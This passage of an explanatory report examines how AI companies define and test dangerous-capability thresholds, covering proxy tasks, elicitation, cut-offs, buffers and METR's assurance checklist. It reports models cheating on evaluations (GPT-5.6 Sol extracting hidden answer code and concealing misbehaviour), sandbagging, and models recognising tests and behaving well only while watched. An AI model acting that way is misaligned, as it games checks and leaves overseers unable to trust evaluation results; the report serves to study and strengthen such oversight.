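| Advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could cause a catastrophe | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks as hard as the real ones, with and without the model |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the level of top experts | More states could secretly develop advanced weapons | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best specialists |
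| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Attacks on power and water supplies; theft of AI models | Mid-level professionals attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Defenders could not repair flaws fast enough | Researchers use the model, and testers measure how many more flaws they find |
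| Making professional persuasion far cheaper | Manipulation of elections | Experts try to beat the best known cost per vote changed |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Many dangers could arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them | The model attempts the real work of AI researchers; the company also looks for faster progress |

The test of a state weapons programme has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American nuclear weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. The experiment measured what capable newcomers could do, and a company has to find out the same about people who use its model.

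Some of the six candidate thresholds are better supported than others. Karnofsky and his collaborators made only rough estimates of the damage, and he thinks the case for the two cyber thresholds is probably weaker than the case for some of the others. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How the companies word their thresholds

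OpenAI has two levels for each kind of danger. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases a risk that already exists, and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons, and another for AI research. In the table, a *zero-day exploit* is an attack on a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

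| Danger | Operative wording | What would settle it | Who could observe it | Would two honest assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic: "significantly help"; OpenAI High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance"; Google DeepMind in 2024: "significantly enabling a non-expert" | Novices with the model complete safe versions of the hardest steps far more often than novices without it | The company, or an outside laboratory with access to the unfiltered model | On the result, yes; on whether the help is "significant" or "meaningful", often not |
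| New weapons | Anthropic: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise"; OpenAI Critical: help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | A skilled team without a leading specialist solves safe design problems as well as a team that has one | Governments and a few specialised laboratories | Probably not, because such teams are rare and their projects differ |
| Cyber attacks | OpenAI High: "removes existing bottlenecks"; OpenAI Critical: zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The model attacks real, well-protected systems successfully without human help | The company, security researchers with access, and the software's makers | On whether an attack works, yes; on how many systems are "many", no |
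| Replacing AI researchers | Anthropic: "fully substitute for" its research staff; OpenAI High: like giving each researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | The model does the staff's work for months at a comparable cost | The company | On full replacement, probably; on the quality of an assistant, less so |
| Faster AI progress | Anthropic: "double the rate of progress"; OpenAI Critical: a new generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | Progress reaches the stated speed, and AI is a likely cause | Mostly the company | On the dates, yes; on how to measure progress and what caused it, often not |

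The thresholds for known weapons are very similar, but the differences could decide a close case. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by helping someone create a weapon, but to meet Anthropic's it must also help them deploy it. OpenAI also specifies the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Fixing the baseline year prevents the threshold from rising as AI improves. If a company compared each new model with those already on the market, every release could seem to add little risk, even though the total risk had grown a great deal. Meta's framework had this weakness when Stelling and colleagues assessed it, because it covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. A rival's equally capable model could therefore take Meta's model out of scope. But a fixed baseline is harder to test against, because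 the comparison group has to work without tools that people now use every day.

Anthropic gives an unusually precise description of the attackers in its threshold for new weapons. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities, and a skill that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. These details help an assessor understand the threat, but the threshold is still hard to test because a realistic trial would need several such teams.

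Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework tied its critical capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. The company described its levels for misaligned models as exploratory and illustrative.

#### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has the same two parts as Karnofsky's. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress at least doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

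Doubling the rate of progress squares the gain made in a year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level either by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by speeding up progress to five times its 2024 pace for several months. If progress in Anthropic's example were five times as fast for a full year, the gain would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. A threefold acceleration caused by AI could cross Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of the speed in OpenAI's.

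Several parts of Anthropic's test call for judgement. The company has to combine many abilities into one measure of progress, estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, and decide how much of the difference is due to automation. It can also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. When Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in April, it explained that readers could have taken the earlier version to mean a doubling of either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The company made another revision in July and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

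The July revision also covers the case where AI does much of the research but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect acceleration. That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement. But a model could do most of the company's research, fall slightly short of replacing everyone, and cross neither part of the threshold. That model would still matter if the concern is how much a company depends on AI systems that might sabotage its work. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which may apply to such a model.

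### Real-world outcomes and benchmark scores

All these thresholds describe something a model could do in the world, which ties them closely to the danger but makes them hard to test. A company could instead set the threshold as a score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Anyone who can run the benchmark can check whether the model has crossed the threshold.

xAI's experience shows why outsiders might prefer this. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. Critics could point to the conflict because the thresholds were definite enough to compare with test results. It would have been much harder to show that Grok 4 gave attackers "meaningful" help.

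But a benchmark may measure the wrong thing. When Karnofsky wrote, most of the tests in companies' frameworks, such as answering questions about biological weapons, were much easier than the dangerous activities they stood for. A model that did badly on them was probably far from any sensible threshold, but one that did well might be dangerous or might merely know a lot of facts. Easy tests can therefore rule out an ability only until models start to pass them.

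In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score would have crossed any threshold set on the benchmark, but OpenAI worried about *contamination*, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage.

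OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, gives evidence for the company's conclusion that the model Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

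The new attacks are strong evidence because they worked against real software, and the software's makers can confirm the flaws. But whether they met the threshold was open to dispute, because it requires exploits in "many" critical systems, or entirely new strategies for attacking well-protected targets, and OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of a Critical rating could have argued that two systems are not many, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

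OpenAI also decided what evidence would settle the question while results were coming in. Its framework states the thresholds but does not discuss the details of the tests, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The company was already planning to revise the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

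Karnofsky's limit evals can combine the two kinds of threshold. The company states the threshold as a real-world outcome and names the most demanding practical test of it, the limit eval. If a model passes, the company assumes the model may well have the ability and strengthens its safeguards, because no harder practical test remains to show otherwise. For routine use, the company designs cheaper tests of skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that fails these tests can be cleared without running the limit eval, while passing them means only that the company has to run a harder test.

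Anthropic has argued against fixing tests in advance. When it dropped its prespecified evaluations in 2024, it said that they might miss emerging risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. In its 2026 policy, the company says it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a good reason not to promise to use one benchmark for years, but a weaker reason not to name a limit eval. An experiment in which novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps would remain relevant long after a set of questions had gone out of date. Such a trial is slow and expensive, however, and good results in a laboratory wouldn't prove that people could cause a catastrophe outside it.

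### Thresholds on risk

A company could also set its limit on risk itself, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose the maker of the imagined chatbot will accept at most ten expected deaths a year from biological attacks that use it, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The chatbot may then cause no more than one extra attack every thousand years on average, or 0.001 a year. The number it causes is

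extra attacks per year = N × s × (p − p₀)

where N is the number of serious attempts each year, s is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, p is an attacker's chance of success with the chatbot's help, and p₀ is the chance without it.

If there are ten attempts a year and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without help, a chatbot with no safeguards can be allowed to raise that chance to at most 0.02%. With filters that stop 99% of attackers, the limit rises to about 1%. Above that level, the present safeguards are no longer enough. The company can also watch for evidence that the filters are weaker than assumed. If testers find that the filters stop only 90% of attackers, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

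The same formula shows why such limits are hard to use and can look much more exact than the knowledge behind them. A hundred attempts a year instead of ten would also reduce the limit to about 0.1%, and nobody knows the number of attempts that accurately. The chance of success is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it was below 1%, the company would need about 300 novices to try and all of them to fail.

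Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in numbers but does not state what probability of it would be acceptable. One reason is probably that probability and severity are hard to estimate. Companies may also hold back because detailed commitments can expose them to legal claims and because it would be awkward to publish an acceptable number of deaths.

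Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that declines to state a limit on risk still accepts some level of it through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find it hard to examine that level or notice when it rises. They want companies to state how much risk they will tolerate and use that to set both the capability threshold and the strength of the safeguards. The company would still test the model's abilities day to day, but it would have to publish assumptions such as "ten attempts a year" and "99% of attackers stopped", which critics could challenge one at a time.

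### How measurable the thresholds are

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from a proposal that adapts the methods of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions, with equal weight for each area. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it fully meets.

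Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risks, the area that includes thresholds. So companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying each other, but nobody has yet worked out how to define thresholds well.

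*Key risk indicators*, which include capability thresholds, show how dangerous a model might be. *Key control indicators* show whether its safeguards are strong enough.

| What the company had to define | Scores |
|---|---|
| Level of danger, in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 50%; Google DeepMind 25% |
| Level of danger, in numbers | Eight of the twelve companies 10% or less |
| Security against theft of the model, in words | G42 90%; Google DeepMind and Meta 75%; OpenAI 10% |
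| Security against theft of the model, in numbers | Google DeepMind 50%; ten companies 0% |
| Protection against misuse, in words | OpenAI 75%; Anthropic 50%; Meta 10% |
| Protection against misuse, in numbers | No company above 10% |
| Assurance that the model will not cause harm of its own accord | OpenAI 50%; Google DeepMind 25%; eight companies 0% |

The low scores for protection against misuse are especially awkward for companies that rely on filters to justify releasing capable models. Stelling and colleagues would accept a commitment such as keeping the success rate of *jailbreaks* (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) below 1%, but they found no company that had made one. An outsider could read in a framework that a dangerous model needs strong filters and still have no way to tell whether the filters were strong enough.

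The study measures what companies wrote down, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. It also gives credit for having a threshold without assessing whether it is set at the right level, so a company could score well with a precise limit that a model would cross only after becoming dangerous.

Some of the scores depend on the researchers' judgement. One person first scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed the results. The researchers publish their reasons for every score, which lets readers disagree, but they did not measure how often people scoring independently would give the same score. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third overall and had the highest score for describing security in words.

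The scores are also partly out of date, because the researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. The new policy has a number for the speed of AI progress but still none for how much help with a known weapon is "significant".

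## Choosing tests and cut-offs

To turn a threshold such as "able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon" into a test, a company picks a task it can run safely, decides how hard its testers will try, sets the score that counts as a warning, and writes down what it will conclude from each possible result. The company can make a dangerous model look harmless at any of these steps, often without meaning to.

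### The proxy task

A *proxy task* is a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. For the imagined chatbot, it could be a set of 100 problems in planning and troubleshooting harmless laboratory work, about as hard as the steps that stop most novices. The company has to know whether the proxy is easier or harder than the real activity, because that determines what a result shows. Failing an easier proxy can rule out the dangerous ability, but passing it can't confirm that the model has it. With a harder proxy, a pass is informative and a failure shows little.

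*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It asks companies to state which scores would rule an ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Its invented example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% is very unlikely to be able to give expert help in a real laboratory, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of the ability, and the company then has to test further. The imagined company also registers its cut-off with an outside body, and admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most weapon-makers would not need. STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could follow it fully and still run a bad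 test.

The assumption that a proxy is easier than real life can be wrong. METR relied on this assumption in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It had found that AI agents do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. For example, agents that solved hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what a model can do in the world. Anyone who uses this reasoning should state in advance that the assumption would be proved wrong if a model succeeded in real work at tasks it fails in the test.

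### Elicitation and scoring

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard. One basic technique for getting better results is *best-of-N*, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attacker who made ten attempts and could recognise a good answer would have the same chance of success. Another technique is *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step before it answers.

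When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques like these. It judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and began tracking such gaps. That judgment may well have been right for the models of 2024, but Anthropic could only estimate what the missing techniques would have added, and the same omission would matter far more for a model close to a threshold.

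The company should therefore commit in writing to a level of testing effort before the test begins, including the model version, which filters are off, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at a task. This was METR's largest budget to that point, and the model's performance improved little after the first 5 million tokens. METR also tried two other *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and both seemed to do worse than its own. These checks are more convincing than a general assurance that the testers tried hard, because they show that more computing would probably not have changed the result, although an untried technique might have.

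The scoring rule can matter even more. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and above 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

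If a company had set a tripwire at 40 hours without a rule about cheating, it could have chosen whether to report a result above or below it. A rule would have prevented that, but METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, including the one from its usual rule. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A company also needs to decide in advance what it will do when a test produces no usable result.

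### The cut-off

Suppose the chatbot's maker thinks that a model able to guide a novice would solve at least half of all problems like the 100 in its test. It sets the cut-off at 50%, and the chatbot solves 44. The company could announce that the chatbot is below the line. But the 100 problems are only a sample of those it could have set, and a different sample would have given a different score. The 95% interval is roughly

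0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100), or about 34% to 54%.

The interval includes 50%, so the result does not rule the threshold out. The company might object that it only needs to guard against one error, that of clearing a model which is really at or above 50%. If it accepts a 5% chance of that error, it can use a one-sided test, but the upper limit is still about 52%. For a score of 44% to rule out 50%, the number of problems has to be about

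n = (1.645 ÷ 0.06)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 188.

Here 0.06 is the gap between the score and the cut-off, 1.645 is the number of standard errors for a one-sided 5% chance of error, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance for a model exactly at the cut-off. So the company would need about 190 problems, and the chatbot would have to keep scoring 44%.

The company can work all this out before testing and publish what each result will mean.

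| Problems solved out of 100 | Meaning | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| 41 or fewer | The chatbot is below the cut-off | Use the result in the safety case, if the testers followed the elicitation plan |
| 42 to 58 | Unclear | Treat the cut-off as crossed until a second test, with its size already fixed, gives a clear result |
| 59 or more | The chatbot is above the cut-off | Hold the release and run the trial with novices |

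A model exactly on the line has about a 4% chance of scoring in the top row. With only 20 problems, the unclear band would run from 6 to 14, or 30% to 70%, and most results near the cut-off would be inconclusive. The company has to fix the size of the second test in advance because it could otherwise add a few problems at a time and stop as soon as the result looked safe. Mayo warns against this kind of repeated sampling, which would clear dangerous models more than 5% of the time.

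The calculation also assumes that the problems are independent and representative, which is optimistic. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, even though it used 170 tasks. When it excluded seven tasks it had identified as faulty, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Much of METR's uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Since every model faces much the same tasks, the errors in their estimates tend to go in the same direction, and METR can compare two models more reliably than it can measure either one. A company could therefore set a tripwire on the improvement over its previous model, but several small improvements could then take a model past the threshold without triggering the tripwire.

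### The buffer

A cut-off placed exactly at the threshold gives the company no time to react. The next version may become more capable before anyone tests it, and users may get more out of the released model than the testers did. Suppose the chatbot's maker expects its score to rise by 10 percentage points before the next round of tests, and thinks that outsiders' tools could add another 5. It should move the cut-off from 50% to 35%. The chatbot's score of 44% is above the new cut-off, so the company has to prepare its safeguards whether or not the true figure is above 50%.

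The cut-off needs a further margin for chance errors. A model whose true rate is exactly 35% will score below 35 almost half the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the company has to set the cut-off at 27. A lower cut-off also stops more harmless models, so the right figure depends on how much harm a delay would do compared with a missed danger.

Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to raise an alarm while a model still had about one-sixth of the effective computing power of a dangerous one. The 2024 review found that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish this sixfold buffer. Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical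 predictions later. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. That is a reasonable aim, but other things being equal, a longer interval needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic had been unable to demonstrate the old one.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a tester can calculate a margin openly. METR estimated a range of growth rates in time horizon from OpenAI's earlier models. It then treated the new model as 60 days older than it was, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in-house, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other projection methods gave less than 20 hours, which METR thought was still too low for a model to speed up AI researchers tenfold or to survive on its own outside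 human control.

Because METR published the projection, outsiders can compare it with what happened. The estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came about a month after the six-month period ended, is consistent with the projection. It is only weak confirmation, because its interval reached 40 hours and the figure depended on how METR scored cheating. METR had also warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing could invalidate the projection.

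### Saturation

A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Every new model then crosses the cut-off, and the company learns nothing about which ones are dangerous. The company may also get used to explaining away results above the cut-off.

Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizon take people eight hours or less. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), frontier models could already complete many of these, so METR was building longer ones. To estimate the longest time horizon the existing tasks could measure, METR had also constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Even that was generous, because the composite benefited from every agent's luckiest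 attempts. METR used a revised set of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the resulting time horizon of over 270 hours was still far outside the range METR considered reliable.

Because a tester can estimate the ceiling early, a company can say beforehand when it will stop relying on a test. The chatbot's maker might commit to having a harder test ready before any model solves 70 of the 100 problems. Without a replacement, the company has to decide by judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic still placed its model Claude Opus 4.6 below the AI research threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out had become harder and more subjective than it would like.

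### What an alarm or a pass is worth

Doctors face a similar problem with screening tests. Researchers judge a medical test by its *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of test accuracy, explains that researchers measure both against a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who is sick.

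Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 such models, the test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 14%. Of the 9,425 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to about 0.2%.

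An alarm from this test is therefore a reason to stop and investigate, even though it is probably false. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous would be about 72%. A company that expects most alarms to be false should have the second test ready, because otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss the first alarm.

How strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe depends on how often the test misses dangerous models and how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing. The table uses an assumed false alarm rate of 5% throughout.

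| Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous models caught | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 8.6% |

If a model had a 10% chance of being unsafe at the start, it is still more likely to be unsafe after passing the good test than the 1% model was before testing. Readers can't work out the remaining risk from a reported pass unless the company also gives its starting estimate.

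The detection rate is also hard to establish for AI, because nobody has a large reference set of models known to be dangerous. Testers use artificial examples instead. METR used GPT-5 to search other models' reasoning for signs of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, and it caught 79% of the artificial examples in METR's dataset. That is close to the 80% assumed above, but a model that was trying to hide its abilities might be much harder to catch. For cheating, METR could check some alarms by hand. Its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and staff confirmed 14 of them.

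### Models that recognise tests

Suppose that dangerous models can often tell when they are being tested, and behave well until the test is over. If this cuts the detection rate from 80% to 20%, then 80 of the 100 dangerous models pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only slightly, from 1% to 0.8%.

The test's results would look much the same as before, with 9,485 of the 10,000 models passing instead of 9,425. The scores would be accurate and the transcripts genuine, but good behaviour in the test would no longer be a reason to expect good behaviour with users. This makes evaluation awareness an undercutting defeater, and running more of the same test would only produce more passes with the same problem. The company has to measure evaluation awareness separately and set a cut-off for it. If the measurement crosses that cut-off, a pass on the main test counts as unclear.

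Models are already good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

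These scores depend on which questions and real transcripts the researchers used. A fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. Every model also rated conversations written by Claude as more lifelike. The models may not have answered honestly, and the researchers did not test whether they did.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from acting on it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test in their reasoning had little effect on open models' answers. Schoen and colleagues found that such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions, so part of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models noticing the test. In another experiment,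 researchers further trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so searching their reasoning for such remarks would miss the effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

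A tripwire based on how much the model's behaviour changes between tests and real use would therefore be more useful than one based on recognition alone. All 12 models would have set off a recognition tripwire placed at an AUROC of 0.75. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to write code differently in tests. When they adjusted the model's internal activity towards what it shows in real use, the test behaviour became less common. The chatbot's maker could make the same adjustment during its safety test and treat a pass as unclear if misbehaviour rose by more than, say, two percentage points. It could also compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in samples of live traffic after release. Most outside testers could not make the adjustment themselves because it requires access to the model's internals.

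The earlier calculation can help the company set the cut-off. For a pass to lower the chance of danger from 1% to at most 0.5%, the test has to catch at least 53% of dangerous models. To measure the share it catches, the company can plant models that misbehave only when they detect no sign of a test. If the share falls below 53%, the company stops counting passes as evidence of safety.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documents in which an outside evaluator would not rely on a pass and declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was the right decision, since a pass is weaker evidence of alignment when the model may have recognised the test. But the developer still had to decide, without the assessment, whether to release the model. A rule fixed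 in advance would settle whether a missing assessment counts against the model.

Testers can also look for sandbagging in a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks easily, so it examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning. A monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. This check is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

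METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sound, but it makes a tripwire harder to design, because even a low count of misbehaviour is not reassuring by itself. The company would have to say what other evidence, such as success in catching planted misbehaviour, would show that the model rarely misbehaved.

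### Studies slower than model releases

The most convincing tests often take longest. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 software tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes this as a snapshot of early-2025 AI and recommends the method as an early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. By that November, METR was running a larger version with around 40 developers. If a tripwire depends on such a trial, the models tested will usually have been replaced by the time the results arrive. Asking developers how much AI helps them is quicker, but in the first trial their answers would have been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

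Even quick tests can be rushed. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another version three days later. It learned on 11 November that the second version was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testing before release sometimes happens under significant time constraints. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

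A company can use both kinds of test if it decides how to combine them. The chatbot's maker could run the novice trial on its current model while it trains the next one, and use the 100 problems to estimate how much the new model has improved. If the older model already gives novices substantial help, the company should presume that a better one does too. It should also set a deadline for the trial and treat a missing result as unclear, because otherwise it has a reason to let the trial run late.

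### METR's assurance checklist

An outside tester cannot see much of what might make a score misleading. The developer may have trained the model in a way that suppressed the ability being tested, or its staff may have a tool that greatly improves the model's performance. To address this, METR introduced an *assurance checklist* in 2025, a set of questions for the developer about the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. METR first used it for GPT-5, and reported that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence that the measured abilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

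METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of the answers. The table condenses those answers, and its last column gives a hypothetical observation that would contradict each one.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and there was no direct pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | Training records show that the model lost reward for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning |
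| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured abilities fit the trend, and there is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor than METR assumed | An earlier internal test shows a sharp jump in either ability |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts them, and has shared any technique that drastically improves performance | Staff were using a tool that doubled the model's time horizon |
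| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, and keeps some human oversight of security-critical functions | Access logs show the model changing safety tests without review |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | OpenAI already had a model well above the projected trend |

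The checklist records assumptions that would otherwise go unstated as dated statements by the company, which knows whether they are true and can't later say that nobody asked. If one proves false, an outsider can tell which part of METR's conclusion is no longer supported.

But METR did not verify the answers and assumed for the assessment that they were true. Phrases such as "direct pressure", "drastically" and "some human oversight" could also be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

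OpenAI gave METR updated answers for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with information about incidents inside the company. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes going further by analysing a developer's internal incidents and examining whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. This would let METR check some of the assurances it had to take on trust in 2025, if developers agreed to give it the records.

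## Watching for defeating evidence after release

Tests before release cover only the users, tools and attacks that the testers thought of. All of these change once the imagined chatbot is public, so a claim that was true in March may be false by June. Other claims were false from the start, but the evidence against them appears only with wide use.

### What changes after release

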